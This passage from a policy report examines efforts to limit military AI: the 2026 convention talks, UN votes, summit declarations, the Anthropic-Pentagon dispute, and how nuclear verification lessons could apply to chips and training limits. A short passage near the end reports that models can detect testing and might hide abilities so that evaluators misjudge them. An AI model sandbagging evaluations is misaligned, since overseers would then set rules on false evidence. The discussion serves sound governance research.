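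Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and parts of his account come from conversations in the corridors, but the published result matches his account. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome, while the conference's Swiss president called it a "significant step forward".

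The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters less than the lack of a specified legal form. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, which Russia had proposed, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. That committee knew it was writing a convention and could vote if consensus failed. The group in Geneva has neither advantage, so any government can refuse a binding text in 2028 as Russia did in 2026.

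Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames the weaker result on Russia, while Jurist and Løvold also blame the United States. Russia seems to have done most of the blocking in the last hours, but the United States had also opposed a treaty and wanted voluntary norms. The two governments had rival plans in 1946 and each accused the other of preventing agreement, but on autonomous weapons they largely agree, and most other governments disagree with both.

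### Ways around the veto

The convention's parties customarily decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN Atomic Energy Commission could adopt Baruch's principles over Soviet objections, but doing so did not help it get a treaty.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points to Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol and requires the Secretary-General to call a conference if a majority of parties, at least 65, agree. In September, Human Rights Watch reported that 70 parties supported negotiations, enough to call a conference if they all agreed to use this route, which Panama suggested exploring. However, Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt any protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus, so a majority could start the talks but still have trouble finishing them.

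Governments could instead negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. The closest nuclear example is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. A treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons could still shape what other armies buy and what the public tolerates, but it wouldn't limit the forces most likely to use these weapons.

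Supporters of a treaty cite several counts of governments, which measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. By the middle of the review conference the number was 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, however, says this total includes states that were merely open to the idea. Much larger majorities have voted for UN General Assembly resolutions, which require less of them.

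### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly can recommend rules to states but cannot impose them. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The votes in favour were 164, 161, 156 and 163.

The main change has been in the position of the United States, which voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. On 29 October 2026 it was again among five opponents, with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, while nine states abstained (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). That resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument" but did not require a treaty. Three weeks later, Russia's objection blocked Schialer's proposal despite the 163 votes in favour of the resolution.

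The 2024 resolution also led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that officials from 96 countries attended. Some governments welcomed the meeting because states outside the convention could take part, though they could not negotiate.

A separate series of resolutions covers other military uses of AI. The Netherlands and South Korea led the first, resolution 79/239, which the Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to two (Russia and North Korea), with five abstentions. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, including decision-support systems, which the Geneva talks mostly leave out. A follow-up resolution in 2025 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, but these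 had no mandate to write rules.

AI in nuclear command has divided governments more. In November 2025 the First Committee approved its first resolution on the subject by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. The resolution called on nuclear-armed states to keep human control over their nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Washington had already promised to keep a human in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it didn't want other countries to set rules for its nuclear forces.

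### Summits and declarations

Since 2023, governments have also made promises at a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain and in their own statements. None of the promises in the table is binding or provides for inspection.

| Promise | Supporters | Stayed out | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which was not invited | Develop and use military AI responsibly |
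| US-led political declaration, final text November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | China, Russia | Legal reviews, testing, training, senior oversight, ability to switch systems off |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China, Russia | Human control over nuclear decisions; risk assessments |
| Biden-Xi statement, Lima, November 2024 | United States, China | All other nuclear-armed states | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
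| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | United States, China | Human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing, sharing information on national oversight |

The summit declarations have lost the support of the two countries whose restraint matters most. The United States and China both supported the vague text of 2023, but China rejected the more detailed blueprint in Seoul, and neither country would sign the most recent text, in 2026. Poor relations between Washington and its European allies may explain part of the drop in support, so it doesn't prove that governments have changed their minds about every principle.

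The political declaration's ten measures remain a useful description of careful practice, even though the administration that wrote it has left office. They include testing systems for their intended uses and training the people who operate them, but they don't require anyone to give up a capability. A government can decide for itself whether it has complied and need not tell anyone how it reached that conclusion.

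### Human control over nuclear use

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two governments had said this together. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

The agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the final decision. It would allow AI to analyse radar data, warn of incoming missiles and recommend a response, after which a president might have a few minutes to decide. A false warning could mislead a person formally in control. The Seoul blueprint covers more and calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The first version of the American political declaration contained almost the same sentence, but the United States removed it from the final version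 in November 2023.

The two leaders did not define human control in Lima or arrange any way to check it. The commitment was easy to make because neither government wanted to hand a launch decision to software. It may still be useful, because officers who object to automating part of nuclear command can point to it, and a later government that abandoned it would have to explain why.

### American and Chinese policy

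The American military's main rule, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend bases and ships against sudden attack under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon can change it without asking Congress, and may do so in the revision ordered in June 2026.

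Congress has gone a little further on nuclear weapons. In the defence law for 2025, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle that a human must act to carry out the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy that leaves the details to the armed forces.

China has said more about international rules than about its own forces. In a 2021 position paper, it asked states to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military superiority through AI. In 2022, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons with five characteristics: they kill, act without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can evolve beyond human expectations. A ban on systems with all five would barely constrain China, since hardly any army would want a weapon it could not stop. China has published no equivalent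 of the US Directive 3000.09, so its practice is difficult to compare with American practice.

At the September meeting, Chinese diplomats supported developing rules by consensus. This kept them on good terms with the majority without committing them to a treaty. Because other governments were opposed, China did not have to choose between keeping the majority's goodwill and avoiding a commitment.

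### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, clashed over limits on American military AI. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its Claude models were already in use on classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". He then gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

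Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person, and would endanger soldiers as well as civilians. He did not rule out autonomous weapons permanently and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, because the government may legally buy scattered records about someone and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of that person's life.

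Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, and that the law and their own policies already dealt with both. They objected to letting a company decide what the armed forces could do with a tool they had bought, especially if the company might interfere during an operation. They had a point about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. But if the Pentagon had no plans for either use, the two exclusions would hardly have limited what it did.

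President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave them six months to make the change. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts what defence contractors may do with its models. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views, but the courts left one of the two designations in place.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said the contract would bar its models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could weaken this protection by relaxing Directive 3000.09.

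Anthropic owned its models and could refuse to supply them on the Pentagon's terms. No company was in quite this position in 1945, when the government owned the plants that made fissile material. Companies such as DuPont, which ran the plutonium works at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, had no claim on the product, and Franck's committee could only offer advice. Owning the models gave Anthropic leverage, but a supplier has much less of it when its competitors sell something similar.

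### The four tasks of 1946

Current rules for military AI do very little towards any of the four tasks that the General Assembly gave its Atomic Energy Commission in resolution 1(I). Most of these rules concern how armed forces fight and how carefully they test their systems, which the resolution did not mention. The 1946 plans would have taken atomic bombs away from national armies, but nearly every government now assumes that armies will keep using AI.

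| Task in 1946 | Counterpart for military AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange basic scientific information for peaceful ends | No dedicated agreement. Researchers publish much basic AI science, and the United States has suggested voluntary exchanges on how armed forces apply the law | Any duty to share |
| Control the technology so that states use it only for peaceful purposes | None | No current instrument has this aim |
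| Eliminate the weapons from national armaments | None in force. The ICRC and many states want to ban some autonomous weapons | A binding ban, and any plan to remove decision-support systems or military frontier models |
| Protect states that comply, through inspection and other safeguards | None. Legal reviews are national, and the promises made at summits are voluntary | Inspectors, required declarations and agreed penalties |

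## Could limits on military AI be verified?

Inspectors could probably verify a limit on training frontier models, because training takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. But some of the tools inspectors would need do not exist yet. A ban on autonomous weapons would be much harder to verify, since an army can change a drone's software in minutes. Nobody knows how to confirm from outside that a person controls a nuclear launch.

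The closest precedents are the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited nuclear weapons already in service. These treaties let two rivals check each other's armed forces, whereas IAEA inspectors check civilian material. The treaties worked best when they limited things each side could count.

### Counting silos from space

American and Soviet negotiators tended to limit activities they could observe. Around 1960 they discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which can be hard to distinguish from earthquakes.

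The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) took the same approach. In May 1972 the two governments signed an interim agreement, SALT I, that barred both from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. They also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Both sides checked these limits with satellites and other intelligence. Silos take months to dig and cannot move, so satellite photographs were good enough to count them. The photographs could not show how many spare missiles were in warehouses, which is one reason the agreement limited launchers rather than missiles.

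Warheads were even harder to count than missiles. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the treaties mainly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and used agreed counting rules for warheads. The negotiators wanted to prevent a surprise attack that would destroy the other side's ability to retaliate, and a warhead in storage could not be used in one.

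### Inspectors at missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first of these agreements to let each side send inspectors into the other's country. The two sides destroyed 2,692 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty banned every missile in that range, whatever warhead it carried, so inspectors did not have to establish which were nuclear. *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (Glaser, 2024) counts about 850 inspections, nearly all before 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended.

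The banned Soviet SS-20 looked very much like the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, and the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart. At Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled the SS-25, a team of up to 30 Americans lived near the factory, watched its exits and could X-ray what came out.

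New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose to show the warheads under covers, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Since the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose, they risked exposure if they lied about any missile.

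Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, as McNamara notes, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Neither country now has a right to inspect the other's nuclear forces.

The INF Treaty collapsed over a dispute about a missile's range. The United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometres. Russia denied this and displayed the missile's canister and launcher in January 2019, but nobody can determine a missile's range from its canister. The United States left the treaty that August. Mayhew and colleagues blame the collapse partly on the parties' failure to make full use of the treaty's commission for settling such disputes. Quieter talks might have helped, but disputes about what a weapon can do are harder to settle than disputes about how many there are,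 and most disputes about military AI would be about what it can do.

### Vaynman and Volpe's two variables

In the study of dual-use technology mentioned earlier, Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, states need closer monitoring. **Integration** is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, inspectors checking one weapon will learn about many other things, which worsens the conflict between transparency and security.

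Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. Some of their examples are:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships, combat aircraft, tanks: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

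A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American negotiators then stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this separation contributed more to the SALT agreements than better satellites did.

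Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By the late 1970s, both civilians and armed forces depended on satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and at one point the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

Nuclear technology has few uses, but its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. An inspector at a centrifuge plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, which is why many governments have accepted close inspection. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be widely used and its military uses to be hard to tell from civilian ones, and they doubt that states can overcome the resulting problems. They suggest limiting what states do with such technologies, because other states can observe the effects of an action more easily than the possession of a capability.

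The theory fits the record well, but Vaynman and Volpe rated the 24 technologies themselves and put only five in the most difficult group. They left out AI because it is not a weapon or a vehicle for one, so their forecast for AI is an extrapolation. A rule can also avoid the need to tell military uses from civilian ones, as the 1946 proposal to ban all national uranium mines did. A limit on all AI training runs above a certain size would work the same way, but civilian companies would have to obey it too.

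### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

The comparison between chips and uranium draws heavily on work by Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposed that countries declare their advanced AI chips as they now declare nuclear material. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said, and mechanisms on the chips would help show how people had used them.

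Baker argued that nuclear inspections had already overcome similar difficulties. Companies might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. He roughly estimated that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards. He found that the strongest inspection systems had all grown out of weaker ones, so he advised governments to start with a limited system that they could expand. His optimism depended on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owners' data.

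Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, such as New START's. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few states are known to have attempted serious violations under those systems, and any violation that stayed secret would not appear in the record.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues more broadly that large training runs need so much equipment and power that outsiders can detect them, that governments can keep chips from particular buyers, and that the amount of computing can be quantified.

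Chips are easier to account for than uranium because each chip is a single object that can carry a serial number, so inspectors would avoid the measurement errors the IAEA faces at plutonium plants. But a chip used for a forbidden training run may carry no trace of it, while uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors may find years later.

A simple calculation shows what inspectors would be looking for. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A good AI chip might deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds:

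10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

With their servers and cooling, these chips might draw 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Someone who hid only 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to do the same training.

Smugglers have moved enough chips to matter at this scale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, almost a fifth of the number needed.

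A targeting model that recognises vehicles in video might take only 10²⁰ operations to train, a millionth of the limit in the example. Eight of the same chips could train it in nine hours, so a limit on training would miss it.

### What engineers have built

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rates how close each is to use. The table lists those most relevant to a treaty.

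| Method | What it could show | State in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Which chips a site holds | Possible now | Inspectors cannot be there all the time |
| Power and heat monitoring | Where large data centres are | Possible now, but imprecise | Weather simulations and other heavy computing look similar |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether chips are training a model | 95% accurate in tests on cooperative systems | No systematic tests against users who disguise their work |
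| Chip register | Who owns each chip | Feasible soon | Smuggling, and chips sold before the register began |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Feasible soon, using software | Do not show what the chip is doing |
| Training logs | Which model the chips trained | Research protocols | No proof that cheats cannot fool them |
| On-chip counters and off-switches | How much computing a chip has done; can also stop it | Designs, no working prototypes | Owners may tamper with them |

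A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip cannot be more than 150 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years.

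A more ambitious proposal, by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, relies on training logs. Each chip would regularly record a short mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The developer would later tell inspectors how the model was trained. The inspectors would read the logs of a few chips and repeat short parts of the training on computers that both sides trust, to check whether the results match the recorded fingerprints.

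Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. If a country had declared a million chips and secretly used 29,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked about 100 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 29,000. This assumes that the country has registered all its chips and has not falsified their logs.

The closest commercial product is Nvidia's "confidential computing" for the H100. Keys built into the chip at the factory let others check that it is running approved software. Nvidia designed this to protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud company, and it does not protect against physical attacks by the chip's owner. A government that wanted to cheat could attack its own chips in its own laboratories.

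Ansari answers that tampering only has to leave evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals. Even a government with excellent laboratories would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. It could do more damage by persuading or forcing a manufacturer to build in a secret weakness, since every chip would then have it.

Off-switches also raise a political problem, because countries that import chips would be reluctant to depend on equipment that a foreign government could turn off. One proposal would require several governments to approve a large training run, but nobody has worked out the details.

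Ansari cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, they would be common between about 2032 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the mechanisms. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

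### A ban on autonomous weapons

An inspector can see a drone's camera, processor and explosive but not whether its software waits for a pilot's approval. Even reading the software would give little assurance, because the army could install a different version the next day. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest installing devices that report any change to the software, or fixing the permitted program permanently in the hardware. With reporting devices, an innocent update shortly before a crisis might look like a violation. With fixed programs, an army could not update its drones to respond to new jamming or camouflage.

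Lamberth and Scharre also suggest banning weapons by features that inspectors can see. A treaty could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they run, much as the INF Treaty banned missiles regardless of their warheads. Such a ban would be clear, but the two armies in Ukraine use millions of small drones a year, many built from commercial parts. Neither would give them all up to prevent some from choosing their own targets. The idea is more promising for large weapons that few armies have bought yet, such as armed ships without crews.

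Vaynman and Volpe's argument suggests that investigators could check how armies use autonomous weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for investigations of alleged chemical attacks. But such checks are difficult. For example, the wreckage of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia did not establish who had picked the target. An army could keep a sealed record of each attack and publish only the record's mathematical fingerprint, then open the record if someone disputed the attack. This would prove that nobody had changed the record since the fingerprint was published, but not that the record was true.

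Some bans have lasted without inspections, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which armies appear to have kept. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and that states mostly comply because they fear retaliation in kind. Autonomy is valuable in Ukraine because a drone that can finish its attack alone still works when the enemy jams its radio link. An unverified ban on autonomy there would be under far more pressure than the ban on blinding lasers.

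### Human control of nuclear launch

Lamberth and Scharre point out that a rival probably could not observe a limit on AI in nuclear command and control. Inspectors could watch two officers turn their keys in a launch centre, but software might still be able to send the order by another route. The inspectors would also learn nothing about the advice that reached the president. To verify the limit, they would need to see the whole command system, which a nuclear power would be extremely reluctant to show a rival because the rival could learn how to disable it.

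In the 1980s the Soviet Union introduced Perimeter, a partly automatic system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. People involved with it have said that a small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision. The Western public learned of the system only in the early 1990s, and outsiders still cannot confirm how much of it was automatic.

An agreement like the one between Biden and Xi could still hold, because a government has little reason to break it. In the invented example used earlier to explain Coe and Vaynman's theory, if the gain from undetected cheating falls from 30 points to 2, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 60 per cent to about 9 per cent. But Perimeter also shows that the temptation to cheat grows when leaders fear they might die before they could give an order. Protecting leaders and their communications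 may do more to keep people in control than any inspection.

In the meantime, governments could describe their launch procedures to each other and say what they would never automate. These would be confidence-building measures, which lower suspicion without limiting arms. Nobody could verify the descriptions fully, but a false one would give a whistleblower something specific to contradict.

### A limit on frontier training

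To check a limit on AI training, inspectors would count the chips at declared data centres and examine how their owners had used them. They would also have to look for undeclared centres, using satellite images, tips from employees, and records of electricity use and chip sales. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, expects an AI treaty to need a mixture of existing approaches.

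Military data centres would be the hardest to include. A government could train its largest models there if the treaty exempted them, but covering them would require letting foreign inspectors into secret military facilities. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar problem, which was how to check plutonium from weapons without revealing its secret properties. They developed a detector with an "information barrier", which hid the measurements and showed only whether the material met agreed criteria. A comparable device in a data centre might show only whether any training run had exceeded the limit.

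The plutonium project never led to regular inspections, partly because political interest faded. Its designers also had not worked out how inspectors could be sure the equipment was genuine. The same question would arise with AI chips, especially if one of the parties had made them.

Splitting a training run among many small sites would make it harder to find. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion weights on computers spread across several continents and linked by the ordinary internet. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the method weakens any verification system that relies only on finding enormous buildings. A register of chips would still help, because developers would have to obtain the chips even if they scattered them.

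### Copies, better algorithms and weaker inspectors

Even a well-verified limit on training would not control models that already exist. Lamberth and Scharre note that open equivalents of two leading OpenAI models appeared within 15 months, and that Meta's LLaMA model leaked online. Inspectors cannot find a stolen model file by counting chips. Supporters can reply that the limit is meant to prevent more powerful models from being trained, leaving nothing new to copy. This is a good reply if the danger lies in future models, but the limit would do little about the military uses of current ones.

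Armed forces can also adapt civilian models. Further training for a particular purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the original model. In the earlier example, 290 chips could do 1 per cent of the work in 100 days. A limit on training would therefore restrict how capable the models available to armed forces could be, but it would not stop them from using those models for war.

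Better algorithms are a greater threat to the limit itself. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. In image recognition, the computing needed halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a model that took 29,000 chips 100 days to train would need a sixteenth as much computing after three years. The 1,000 hidden chips could then train it in six months instead of nearly eight years.

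*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for pausing large training runs, in which experts would regularly lower the limit as new models matched the performance of older ones with less computing. This could work for some time, but each reduction would bring more civilian users under the rules and require inspectors to find smaller groups of chips. Rivals would also have to agree on every reduction, or trust someone else to decide.

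Another objection is that inspectors may not understand what they are inspecting. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, but judging what an advanced AI system can do may require comparable ability. A test can show that a model has a dangerous skill but cannot prove that it lacks one, and recent models can often detect that they are being tested.

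Limits on computing partly avoid this problem, because an inspector can count chips without understanding the models trained on them. But the experts who set the limit would have to test models to know how much computing had become dangerous. If a model hid some of its abilities in those tests, the experts would set the limit too high, and developers could train dangerous models without inspectors finding a violation.

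## Would an agency modelled on the IAEA suit military AI?

An agency modelled on the IAEA could help govern civilian frontier AI, but it would barely limit the AI that leading armed forces use. IAEA inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons, but they do not inspect the nuclear powers' arsenals. The main proposals for an AI agency have a similar gap. The chemical weapons inspectorate has wider powers and has overseen the destruction of weapons, but most armies no longer valued those weapons much.

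### From OpenAI's proposal to the United Nations

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. *Governance of superintelligence* proposed that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, order audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they released a model. Tracking chips and energy use would help it find large projects. Companies could adopt some of the rules voluntarily before individual countries enforced them.

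OpenAI wanted to exempt models below the threshold, which it thought included the systems of the day. It also argued against trying to stop superintelligence, because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. Yet an authority able to find every large project could also order one to stop. OpenAI's better argument was that the cost of building such systems was falling, which would make a ban harder to enforce each year. But falling costs would also put more projects beyond the reach of the inspectors it proposed.

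On 12 June 2023 Guterres said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today", according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Only governments could create one, so he appointed an advisory body to study the options. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, but not an agency. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in 2025 and restricted both to non-military AI.

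Some people in the AI industry still liked the comparison. AI Frontiers notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited the IAEA as a guide in a 2025 interview.

### Three designs

OpenAI's statement was a few paragraphs long. Other writers worked out who would carry out inspections and why governments would agree to them. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) follows the nuclear system most closely. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body that would certify countries, and in 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's speech.

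| | Who inspects what | What members gain | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belfield** | An international agency checks companies and their largest data centres | Advanced chips, shared research and benefits | Members stop selling them advanced chips until they comply |
| **Trager and colleagues** | An international body certifies national regulators, who inspect companies | Access to other members' markets | Members refuse goods made with their AI, and may refuse to sell them chips |
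| **O'Keefe** | National regulators oversee frontier developers | A share in the benefits of safe AI | Members work together to deny chips and other inputs to states that undercut them |

Belfield's agency would start with easy checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and whether government testers' results matched the companies' claims. Later it would monitor data centres remotely, using methods that show whether chips are busy but not what they are computing. Eventually inspectors might visit the largest sites and examine randomly chosen chips for tampering.

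A separate Secure Chips Agreement would help enforce the agency's rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members from exporting nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply, and Belfield would apply the same rule to large shipments of advanced chips. He thinks controlling chips would give more leverage than controlling nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 companies make each of the dual-use items that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or friendly countries. Chips also go out of date. If a new generation arrived every two years and did twice as much work per chip, a country cut off for four years would need four times as many of its old chips to keep up.

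Cutting off access to new chips is less effective against armed forces. A country that lost access would fall behind in training frontier models, but it could keep running its existing targeting software on its old chips.

Belfield also thinks China would probably stay out of the agency. He cites the general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger at American export controls, and Western fears of espionage. Without China, his agreement would look less like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated together, and more like the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War. He argues that his agreement would at least let China buy advanced chips if it accepted verified rules, when existing controls offered it no way to do so. But this works only if the United States keeps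 those controls, because China has less reason to accept inspectors if it can get good chips without them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

Trager and colleagues borrowed their approach from aviation, where an international organisation audits how governments supervise their airlines, and other countries can refuse flights from places with poor supervision. Under this approach, international inspectors don't need to enter companies. Belfield thinks his own plan differs from this in degree, since his agency could also rely on national regulators for much of the work. The trade penalty seems harder to apply to AI than to aviation, because a customs officer usually cannot tell whether an engineer used a banned model to design a pump, whereas an airline can be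 identified.

Under O'Keefe's plan, an international body would have less to do than under the other two. Its members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits and keep outsiders from undercutting them. Governments could start such a body quickly, but each would have to trust the others' regulators.

### The debate in 2026

The governments' dialogue on AI held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Guterres used the meeting to ask for worldwide controls as civilian chips moved to the battlefield, although the dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), which carried the UN's news report, states that killer robots are "already the norm" on the battlefield. The evidence from Ukraine is disputed and does not support so strong a claim.

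The next day the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, rejected much of the idea. He told a Russian state news agency that he was no great supporter of "what some call AI governance". He thought the world of algorithms was so complex that nobody could keep track of what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone put it all "in one bag" and pretend to manage it. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to work with leading AI companies to get certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Russia's nuclear company Rosatom. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reports in its headline that he opposed global control of AI. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026) describes him as sceptical in the same interview, which fits his words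 better, since he mainly doubted that control was feasible. He also wanted humans to keep the final decision as AI develops, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026).

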